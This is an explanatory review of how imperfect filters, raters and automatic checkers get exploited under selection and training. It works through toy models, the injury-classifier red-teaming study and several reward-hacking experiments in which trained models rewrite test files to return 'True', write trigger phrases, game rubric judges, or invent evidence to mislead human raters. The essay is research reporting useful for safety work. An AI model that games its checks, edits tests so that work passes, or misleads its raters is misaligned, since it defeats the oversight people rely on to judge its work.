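| 3 | 99.8% | 0.006% | 0.16% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | about 0% | 17% | 58% |
| 13 | 38% | about 0% | 62% | 81% |
| 20 | 0.5% | about 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Over the first three rounds of training, the share of bad plans falls from 50% to under 0.2%. Then it starts to rise. Plans with tax mistakes outnumber good plans at round 13 and make up more than 99% of all plans at round 19. The manager's approval rate climbs throughout, so the later rounds look better in her records than the early ones.

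These are the same shares as among plans that survive t independent looks by the same manager. But repeated looks leave fewer plans. Out of a million first drafts, only about 100 would survive 20 looks, nearly all with a tax mistake. After 20 rounds of training, the system can write a million new plans, and about 995,000 of them will have a tax mistake.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a version of this for image generators. Midjourney, for example, offers four images per request. Users pick one to enlarge, and some of the enlarged images end up in datasets that can train later models. In the analysis, a user picks each image with probability proportional to e^r, where r is a reward representing human taste. When users choose from very many images, each round multiplies an image's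 share by e^r divided by the average of e^r, so e^r corresponds to the acceptance rate. When they choose among K images, the factor is at most K. With four images, a kind of image that starts at a 0.01% share therefore needs at least seven rounds to reach half.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the manager's case, the average acceptance rate rises by exactly Var(a)/E[a] per round. Learning stops only when every remaining kind of plan passes equally often, and by then much of the variety may be gone. *SIFR* (2026), a paper on training generative models with rewards, gives this loss of variety as one of two reasons repeated reweighting fails in practice. The other is that training only on approved examples gives the model no explicit signal to avoid the rejected ones.

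The model also covers scores. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) rescales any score with fixed limits to between 0 and 1 and treats the result as the probability of acceptance. The accepted outputs follow the same formula.

### What if every good plan passes?

If the manager instead approves every good plan, the ratio of good plans to tax mistakes stays at 5,000 to 1, as in the first drafts, after any number of rounds. The ordinary bad plans disappear, and the tax mistakes level off at 0.02%. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that the mix approaches the starting distribution restricted to the items with the highest reward, so items that tie for the top keep their original proportions.

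Pure reweighting therefore favors evasion over quality only if the filter also rejects good proposals. If p is the acceptance rate for the blind spot, it overtakes the good plans after about

log(5,000) / log(p/g)

rounds. With p at 1, that is 13 rounds if the manager approves half of the good plans, 81 if she approves 90%, and 848 if she approves 99%. Becoming stricter can backfire. If she starts to approve only a quarter of the good plans and still misses every tax mistake, the takeover comes at round 7.

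The outcome also depends on why she rejects good plans. The table assumes that every good plan has an even chance of approval. Suppose instead that she always approves half of the *kinds* of good plan and never approves the other half. Good plans that always pass then make up 25% of the first drafts, and tax mistakes never exceed 0.04%, but half of the good kinds disappear. A test suite also gives the same kind of plan the same verdict every time, so one round of pure reweighting achieves everything that further rounds could.

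The filter may change too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), preferences shift from round to round, and the power a^t becomes a product of each round's acceptance rates. If the manager learns tax law after round 13 and from then on approves only 2% of plans with tax mistakes, their share falls from 62% to 6% in one round and to 0.3% in two. But if she learns it after round 30, only about one plan in 215,000 is still good. A batch of 10,000 will probably contain none, and reweighting cannot bring back a kind of plan that has disappeared. Chance can also eliminate tax mistakes at the start, since there is a 90% probability that a first batch of 1,000 plans contains none.

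Developers can also keep some of the original data in every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the mix then stays within a bounded distance of the original, though the average reward still rises overall. If 80% of each round's training data is a fresh sample of the original mix, tax mistakes settle at about 0.02% of all plans, but if only half is, they still climb to about a quarter.

### Search creates new proposals

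Reweighting changes only how often existing kinds of proposal appear, whereas search produces new kinds. A human author searches by editing a rejected plan and resubmitting it, and an evolving population searches by producing altered copies of whatever survived. Training a language model falls between reweighting and search, because what the model learns from one approved plan also affects how it writes others.

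A blind spot that no first draft hits is harmless under reweighting, but a search can reach it. It is also no longer enough for the filter to approve every good plan. Suppose an author tries different edits to a bad plan until one version passes. If one edit in ten repairs the fault and one in a hundred merely hides it, 9% of the plans that finally pass are bad. If only one edit in a thousand repairs the fault, the figure is 91%, even if the author has no preference for hiding it, because edits that hide the fault are then ten times as common as edits that repair it.

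How fast a search goes depends on what the filter reveals. A verdict of approve or reject carries at most one bit of information, and averages 0.14 bits if the manager approves 2% of plans. Suppose a bad plan gets past her only when ten yes-or-no details all have particular values. Random drafts would take 1,024 attempts on average. An author who learns only that each draft was rejected, and never repeats a combination, would still take about 512. If the manager gives a score showing how many details are right, eleven attempts are always enough. If she says which ones are wrong, two are enough. Scores and reasons help an honest author repair real faults in the same way, so withholding them slows down honest authors as well as those trying to get a bad plan approved.

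### How repeated feedback wears out a test

Statisticians call the general problem adaptive data analysis. Analysts usually set aside part of their data, the holdout, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. In theory, every check uses fresh data, but Dwork and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that people use the same holdout many times and let the results guide what they try next.

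In a contest with 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and a pass mark of 60%, an entry made of coin flips has less than one chance in a billion of passing. The best of 500 such entries would typically score only about 55%. But a contestant who sees every score can reverse all the answers in any entry that scored below 50%, then submit the majority answer to each question across the 500 entries. This new entry scores about 71%, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers and the majority vote combines that information. On new questions it would score about 50%, because it contains no knowledge of the subject.

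In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) address this problem on machine-learning contest leaderboards. Organizers had been rounding scores and limiting how often people could resubmit, but there was little theory on how much either measure helped. Their Ladder algorithm instead publishes a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. If everyone starts at 50% and the margin is five points, fewer than one coin-flip entry in a thousand produces a new score, so a contestant has almost nothing to combine. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard stays accurate even when contestants adapt to its feedback, and they tested it on real entries from a Kaggle contest.

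A follow-up, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), concludes that some restriction like the Ladder's is inevitable. It also shows that to keep the error below ε when a participant has M accounts, the organizer needs hidden data roughly in proportion to M/ε³. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, and a contestant with ten accounts can use up ten times as much as one with a single account.

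The reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues propose also limits what an analyst learns. The analyst sees the holdout's result only when it clearly disagrees with the result on the training data, and even then with random noise added. Another approach is to separate exploring from confirming. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a scenario in which scientists form hypotheses on one set of data and confirm them on a protected set before publication.

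These methods keep a particular set of questions from becoming less reliable with reuse, a problem that a fresh set would also fix. They do nothing about a blind spot, which a fresh test of the same kind would share. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* draws this distinction for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies the scores. With overfitting, performance improves on the training data and gets worse on new data, though both measure the same task. With over-optimization, the score is only a proxy for quality, as in the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. A new reviewer will notice if the manager's system has only learned the quirks of one month's reviews, but a new reviewer who also never studied tax law won't notice if it has learned that tax mistakes pass.

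### People against an injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that two ways of testing the same filter can give very different results. The researchers trained a small language model as a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Of 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of these, a miss rate of 0.08%. (The 0.174% printed beside this count in the paper is the score above which the classifier rejects a text.) With only two misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. About one in 36,000 of the snippets it accepted contained an injury.

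Contractors then tried to get descriptions of injuries past the classifier. Each success took them 20 minutes on average, or 13 with a software aid. After Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on earlier failures, those times rose to 44 and 26 minutes. Results on ordinary snippets hardly changed, with every version missing two or three injuries, so testing only on ordinary text would not have shown that one version took twice as long to fool as another.

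The contrast may be a little exaggerated. While collecting failures for training, Ziegler and colleagues counted a success when the classifier's score fell below 5%, but the count of two misses comes from a much stricter limit of about 0.2%. If the timed attempts used the looser limit, they were easier. Many of the contractors' later successes were borderline cases in which the text only implied an injury, though the researchers got more blatant examples through. The classifier was tiny by current standards, so the times are weak evidence about today's filters.

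Examples people found that made the final version fail worked almost as well against the earlier versions. This suggests that the weaknesses predated the extra training. Random text hit them only about once in 50,000 snippets.

### Is a proposer that seeks approval an adversary?

The contractors were trying to fool the filter. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether a system that seeks approval is in effect doing the same.

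Some argue that nobody should build a system whose goal is a high rating from its manager, however good the manager is. They compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and the other wants to work hard. If some way of seeming diligent would impress her more than real diligence, only the first child has a reason to look for it. Likewise, a system with that goal gains from any plan that the manager would overrate, and the more plans it can consider, the more likely it is to find one. The manager's employers would then have to keep improving her judgment to counter a search that they were funding themselves.

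The argument is compatible with using ratings in training, because ratings can shape what a system wants without becoming the thing it wants. It also doesn't apply to everyone who compares plans. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best isn't searching for the plan that would most mislead her. The second child can still make terrible mistakes, but he doesn't search for them.

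Critics reply that this moves the difficulty somewhere else. Someone has to instil the love of hard work in the second child, and the mother's feedback is no more reliable for that than for rating his plans. She could end up with a child who loves difficult courses, signs up for harder and harder ones and gets worse and worse grades. The critics add that a grader has to withstand only the system it actually grades, so it doesn't have to be perfect. It can also examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. Considering only three plans doesn't make a system safe either, since a lot of selection may have gone into producing them.

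The defenders answer that small errors in a system's values are less dangerous than small errors in a grader, because the system doesn't search for flaws in its own values. This seems right when the values are roughly correct but slightly imprecise in borderline cases. It's less convincing when training has instilled a similar but wrong goal, such as making pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds, since the system would then pursue that goal with all its ability.

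For someone deciding how far to trust a filter, the dispute is partly about which miss rate to expect. If a system finds the manager's blind spots by chance, she will miss mistakes at roughly her average rate, but if it searches for them, her miss rate could be as high as her worst. Even a well-intentioned system can move toward her blind spots if its developer keeps retraining it on her approvals. In the reweighting model, tax mistakes came to dominate by round 19 even though the drafting system had no goals.

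### Is training on ratings worse than filtering by them?

People who agree that ratings are fallible still disagree about whether it is safer to filter a system's answers by rating or to train the system on the ratings. In the comments on Buck Shlegeris's 2022 post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, one commenter argued that in human writing, sounding well reasoned tends to go with being right. He thought that filtering finished answers keeps that connection, while reinforcement learning can break it.

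Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, turned this intuition into a toy example. A system combines three parts. Part A tries to be both true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. Their outputs a, b and c are normally distributed, with means μ and standard deviations σ. The system gives the parts weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1, so that

truth T = αa + βb

persuasiveness P = αa + γc

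Raters can measure only P. If they keep answers with persuasiveness p, the expected truth is

E[T | P = p] = αμ_A + βμ_B + (p − αμ_A − γμ_C) / (1 + (γσ_C / ασ_A)²)

This rises with p, so filtering for persuasive answers also yields truer ones. Reinforcement learning instead shifts all the weight to A or C, whichever is more persuasive on average.

With equal weights, standard deviations of 1, and means of 1 for A and B, a small change in how persuasive C is can determine whether reinforcement learning or filtering gives truer answers. If C has a mean of 1.2, reinforcement learning gives all the weight to C, and the answers average 1.2 for persuasiveness and 0 for truth. Filtering for equally persuasive answers gives an average truth of 0.9. If C has a mean of 0.9, reinforcement learning gives all the weight to A, and truth and persuasiveness both average 1. Filtering for a persuasiveness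 of 1 gives an average truth of only 0.85.

Marks thought the example had little value beyond expressing the intuition. He doubted that it captures what goes wrong in practice, because real scores also fail under best-of-n and the score in this example doesn't. He also said that filtering would require impractically many answers if C is very persuasive, since hardly any of the original answers would match it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the result comes from a limit on the system's abilities. Because the weights must add up to 1, the system can't become both truer and more persuasive, whereas filtering can pick out rare answers that are both. He thought that with a KL penalty, which lowers the system's reward as it moves away from its original distribution, only a limit of this kind could produce the mismatch.

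Without such a limit, training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its rating. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the same as 1/β rounds of retraining on what users picked, if users choose among very many options. Shlegeris therefore saw no general reason to expect training to be worse than filtering. Whether it is worse depends on how ratings relate to true quality, especially for answers with very high ratings.

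Lawrence Chan gave an example in which the difference is enormous. A system is equally likely to write any of a million and one sentences. A million are ordinary, with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one is a freak rated 100,000. A filter that accepts anything above 99 lets through 10,000 ordinary sentences and the freak, so the freak makes up about one in 10,000 accepted sentences. Chan thought it would be very tricky, if not impossible, to set a KL penalty that improves the ratings without making the system repeat the freak over and over. A penalty strong enough to hold the freak to half of the output raises the average rating of the ordinary sentences only from 50 to about 50.1, which supports his view. The ordinary sentences that pass the filter average 99.5. Retraining on whatever passes the filter would leave the freak at about one in 10,000 after any number of rounds, because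 the filter accepts the freak and the same 10,000 ordinary sentences every time.

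## Do trained models learn blind spots or only repeat old errors?

Training a language model falls somewhere between reweighting old kinds of proposal and searching for new ones. Researchers can now check which it resembles more, because much of this training uses an automatic checker as the filter. They can later use a stricter checker to find which accepted answers were wrong.

The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker, such as a test suite, gives each answer a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer gets an upward push of 0.75 and each failing one a downward push of 0.25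 (many versions then rescale these numbers). A wrong answer that passes gets the same push as a right one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

Some researchers think that this training only selects among answers the model already gave. Errors that the checker accepts become more common only because the answers that fail disappear, which makes right answers more common too. Others think that training teaches the model to exploit the checker, so that accepted errors crowd out right answers. If training only selects, as in the reweighting model, and the checker accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays roughly the same, whereas if training teaches exploitation, that share rises.

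### A leaky test suite in training

The best evidence for selection comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained two versions of the same small coding model on 250 of the MBPP programming tasks, one with rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other with rewards from about 105 automatically generated tests per task instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version with five random seeds for 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, recording the method and the criteria for judging it before the data existed.

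The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but made almost no difference to what the model could do. On 292 tasks outside the training set, the model trained with the stricter tests was 0.20 points better, and the statistical upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Both versions had improved on the untrained model, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap.

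The share of accepted programs that failed the stricter tests was also flat, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the stricter tests, which sometimes rejected correct programs or used inputs that the task did not allow. The confirmed share was 69% under the first version of the audit rules and fell as Zhang excused more of these cases.

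Training had many chances to reinforce errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stricter tests, so training reinforced only apparent errors in those groups. Yet such errors were as common in the first steps as later, and they appeared on the tasks where the untrained model had already made them. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its share of accepted errors during training was 0.80.

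Zhang then looked at 11 cases in which the same kind of wrong output kept passing. In nine, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. In the largest case, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs, so the model was not repeating one trick.

Two other small models gave similar results, with confirmed error shares of 45% and 63%. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps and again found no growth. This result is fairly convincing for one model, but the test on the other would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time. Results on unseen tasks with leaky tests hinted at harm, since the stricter version did 1.6 points better, but in one of the other models the stricter version did worse. All three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, and Zhang makes no claim about larger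 models or longer tasks.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A checker's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, as when the checker has a one-in-five chance of accepting any wrong answer. It is systematic if it depends on something else in the question or the answer. Gupta and Joshi add that a wrong acceptance is exploitable only if the model can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

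Random errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it unless wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones. If a right answer receives an average reward of g and a wrong one p, right answers have an advantage of g − p. With g at 1 and p at 0.5, the signal is half as strong as with a perfect checker. A model cannot learn to cause random errors, because no feature of its answers predicts them.

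The errors of a test suite are systematic, because the same wrong program passes every time. But a program that fools the tests for one task is usually no use on another. Egashira and colleagues studied triggers that worked on every question. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, two language models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and planted different errors in an otherwise perfect checker:

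| What the checker did | Final accuracy, Qwen | Final accuracy, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
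| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo still ended well short of its best when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. In a study that Gupta and Joshi survey, one model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of the questions were reversed.

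The two trigger words had very different effects on accuracy. With "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and did the arithmetic much as before. Accuracy stopped improving because nearly every answer now earned full reward. With "python", the models began to write computer code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. Accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the checker's miss rate had been low at the start.

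To see what made a trigger destructive, Egashira and colleagues repeated the OLMo experiment with 51 three-word phrases. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than others to the same question. They call this second measure the conditional advantage. It is positive if answers with the phrase are right more often than average. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

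| Phrase that always passed | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by", a common phrase that tended to appear with wrong answers, did severe harm. It came from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating them instead of answering. A rarer phrase that also tended to appear with wrong answers did little harm, because it became less common as the model got better at arithmetic. Phrases that tended to appear with right answers became more common as those answers did, and accuracy then levelled off.

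Selection alone can't explain either of the last two rows. Right answers and answers containing the phrase always passed, so their relative shares should have stayed the same. By a rough calculation from the starting figures, about half of the answers should have been right with "reason step by" and about two thirds with "let me verify". The actual figures were 2% and 89%. Training raised the share of answers using the first planted blind spot far above its starting level and nearly eliminated answers using the second.

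The checker's miss rate before training did not predict the outcome well. Accuracy levelled off when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the true value. The models did worse when it accepted near misses on only one side, even though its initial miss rate was lower, presumably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. The trigger's reliability also mattered. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but the models did not collapse completely. When it worked half the time, they ignored it, which makes sense because a right answer then passes more often than one that relies on the trigger.

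The models also learned to avoid unfair rejections. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words, which fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect on it. The basic pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, which trained for 250 steps instead of 500. But Egashira and colleagues planted every error by hand in a single arithmetic task, and few real checkers accept every answer that contains a particular word.

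### Triggers that nobody planted

Models have also found errors in real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study whose checker was a language model that tended to approve answers with a promising opening. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model started submitting empty answers that the judge accepted.

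In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle and the file containing its test. A model could solve the puzzle by combining the given numbers to reach a target, or cheat by editing the target or the test. Reinforcement learning rewarded any submission that passed. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat this way.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the other models on about 15,600 worked examples by a stronger model, o4-mini, before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept only examples that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but the cheating rate in two of them then rose to between 80% and 90%. It stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

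The examples also influenced how the models cheated. A model that had seen them almost always rewrote the test so that it returned "True". One of the two models that had learned without examples instead changed the target number to match a sum it could do. Neither account fully explains these results. The cheating often began before reinforcement learning, which fits the selection account, but reinforcement learning then made it far more common relative to honest solutions. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their differences suggest that susceptibility is hard to predict from size alone.

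Open-ended questions are harder to check than number puzzles, so developers sometimes have a language model judge each answer against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the judge's newly credited criteria a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

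With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the wrongly credited share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. The share on medical questions started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. With a stronger judge, the share was between 15% and 28%, depending on the subject, and did not trend upward.

This measure could rise without any growth in exploitation. If a model gains 61 deserved and 39 undeserved credits early on, and later gains 21 deserved and 39 undeserved, the undeserved share rises from 39% to 65%. So part of the increase may reflect the end of real progress. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so later training did some harm.

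The kinds of wrong credit and their proportions hardly changed during training, and were much the same for both judges. In roughly a third of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, in another third the judge inferred something the answer had not stated, and in the rest the judge accepted too loose a match. The models seem to have gained more credit from existing weaknesses in the judges without finding many new ones.

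A stronger judge did not help where the rubric had a blind spot. On medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time when it judged overall quality. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 10% penalized errors or other undesirable content.

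Mahmoud and colleagues could train only once per setting. Their panel consisted of three language models, which may share some of the judge's weaknesses. But a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it, so the measured share of wrong credits is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Why one loophole spreads and another fades

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for why the studies disagree. It starts with an idealized form of training that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. As in the earlier comparison with filtering, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). Every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so they all get the same factor, e^(1/β). Training is then pure selection, meaning that for each question it changes how often the model's answers pass but not the mix of accepted answers.

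Real training adjusts the model in small steps, and the same parameters produce its answers to every question. If training makes "42" more likely as the answer to one multiplication problem, it may also make "42" more likely on others. Training therefore makes a wrong answer more likely through the questions on which it passes and less likely through those on which it fails.

In the simplest case, the model gives a particular wrong answer equally often on every question, and a push on one question carries over equally to all the others. Let u be the share of questions on which the checker accepts this answer, and V the share of all the model's answers that pass. An acceptance then pushes the answer up by 1 − V, and a rejection pushes it down by V. The net push is proportional to

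u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A wrong answer that passes on half of the questions will become more common while the model's overall pass rate is below 50%, then less common once the rate rises above 50%. One that passes on only one question in 64 will become less common almost from the start. In the manager example, a tax mistake she overlooks in every kind of plan is more likely to spread than a flaw she overlooks only in plans for one warehouse.

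In practice, how often a model gives the same wrong answer varies by question. The effect of training depends on how much of the model's tendency to give that answer falls on questions where it passes the filter, with more weight on questions whose training updates strongly affect the others. Li and colleagues also warn that other effects of sharing parameters are about as large, so the formula indicates a direction but can't predict where training will end.

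Li and colleagues tested the idea on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a model small enough that they could calculate its probability of giving each possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. This kept the number of accepted errors constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, but rose to 16.0% when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

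The fall to 0.025 is clear, but the rise to 0.160 is not. Its standard error was 0.050, the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median was 0.11, which is below the starting value. The evidence for a rise is much stronger with training steps three times as large. The bad share for the fully shared answer then rose in all ten runs, by an average of 0.60, while errors accepted on only one problem still became rarer. At even larger step sizes, these single-problem errors spread too, so whether an error spreads or becomes rarer depends on the training settings as well as the checker.

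Sharing parameters seems to cause the difference. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference almost disappeared. The copies reached about 96% accuracy even when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer.

This matters when choosing which errors in a checker to fix. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to each. They compared two patches that each removed one wrong answer per problem. Fixing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate than fixing the problem-specific ones at the smaller step size, and 38 points more accurate at the larger one. The checker's reward was above 97% in every case, so someone watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

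Only the 38-point gap is good evidence that sharing parameters across problems matters. When each problem had its own parameters, fixing the common error was still 6 points better, because the model was not equally prone to both kinds of error at the start. Subtracting those 6 points leaves about 2 points for sharing at the smaller step size, which could be chance, and about 32 at the larger one. The larger gap is also uncertain, with a standard error of 9 points.

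The idea fits several of the other results. Zhang's test suites accepted errors specific to each task, and exploitation did not grow. Rewriting the test file works on every puzzle, and adding "python" worked on every sum, and both could become dominant. Two results fit less well. Zhang found that accepted errors stayed about as common as before, whereas Li and colleagues would expect task-specific errors to become rarer. "Let me verify" also worked on every sum, yet it faded.

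A possible reason is that right answers can also support each other. For example, a model that learns a general method of addition improves on every sum. In the multiplication experiment, the right answers gave each other almost no such support. Li and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis about the larger studies, and they have not measured u in any of them. Their model had only 101,706 parameters, thousands of times fewer than even Zhang's.

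### People as the checker

Before most of this work on automatic checkers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human preferences made wrong answers more convincing to people. Wen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The rewards during training were automated. A reward model trained on human judgments scored the story answers, while the reward for programs depended on the two easiest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code.

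Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes each to judge an answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly improved. With a reward model built for the story task, people's miss rate rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by 18 points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't explain the increase.

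The trained model sometimes invented evidence about the stories or used only the parts that supported its answer. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary training with human feedback could teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to repeat the work and cast serious doubt on that interpretation. They found that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred words, and in about 87% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model received no story at all, so its scores could reflect how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

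Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave the full stories to both it and the reward model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they went back to the shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result.

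Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information by design, because real raters often can't check a long source. That is a reasonable defense for the reward model's missing story, though the original paper did not mention it. It is less clear why the model writing the answers was also missing most of the text. With so little of the text, that model could seldom increase its reward by being right, so almost the only way left to improve was to make its arguments more persuasive.

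The replication covered just one of the three setups and used no new human judges. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase in people's miss rates would remain after the corrections.

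## Does this happen outside AI?

Laboratory assays, medical tests and hand weeding are also imperfect filters, and researchers have measured what gets past some of them. The proposals range from a fixed collection of molecules to bacteria and weeds that evolve in response to the filter.

| Filter | Proposals (n) | Share that are bad (b) | Miss rate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assay for drug molecules | 70,563 molecules | Over 99.9% | 1.8% |
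| Docking software | Up to 13.2 billion molecules | Nearly all | Depends on how high a score chemists require |
| Chlamydia tests in Sweden | About 150,000 in six months with the affected brands | About 8% | 20% to 64% from one variant |
| Malaria rapid tests | Over 415 million sold in 2022 | Varies by region and season | 9.7% from one missing gene, along Ethiopia's borders |
| Weeding by hand | Every seedling in a paddy, every season | Unknown | Unknown |

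In the two medical cases, an infection passes the filter when the test comes back negative, because the patient then usually goes home untreated. Hardly any of the studies measured g.

### Molecules that clump

Drug discovery often starts with high-throughput screening, in which machines test thousands of molecules to see which ones block a particular protein. Some molecules clump into tiny particles that soak up the protein. In the test, this looks the same as a molecule that blocks the protein by fitting into it. But the clumps also block unrelated proteins, so they are poor starting points for a drug. Detergent breaks up the clumps, which gives chemists a simple second check.

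*A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) tested 70,563 molecules against beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. Of the 1,274 molecules that blocked the enzyme, 1,204 lost their effect in detergent, which breaks up clumps of molecules. Clumping molecules therefore made up 1.7% of the library but 95% of the molecules that blocked the enzyme.

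A follow-up, *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008), explains the other 70 hits. Twenty-five were beta-lactams, the chemical family that includes penicillin. Another 12 reacted with proteins indiscriminately, and 33 either clumped after all or did not block the enzyme reliably. If the beta-lactams are the only good molecules, the assay's miss rate was 1.8%, but 98% of its hits were bad.

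That is mostly due to the low base rate, since only one molecule in about 2,800 was good. Even without the 1,204 clumping molecules, 45 of the remaining 70 hits would have been bad. The assay also rejected some useful molecules. When the researchers picked 16 molecules from the same library and tested them at higher concentrations, two were modest inhibitors.

The rise from 1.7% to 95% is partly due to the screen's definition of clumping, which included only molecules that had already given a false positive in the assay. Feng, Shelat and colleagues (2005), in *High-throughput assays for promiscuous inhibitors*, looked for the particles directly. Of 1,030 drug-like molecules, 39% scattered light in a way that indicated particles, but only 26% blocked the enzyme as clumps do.

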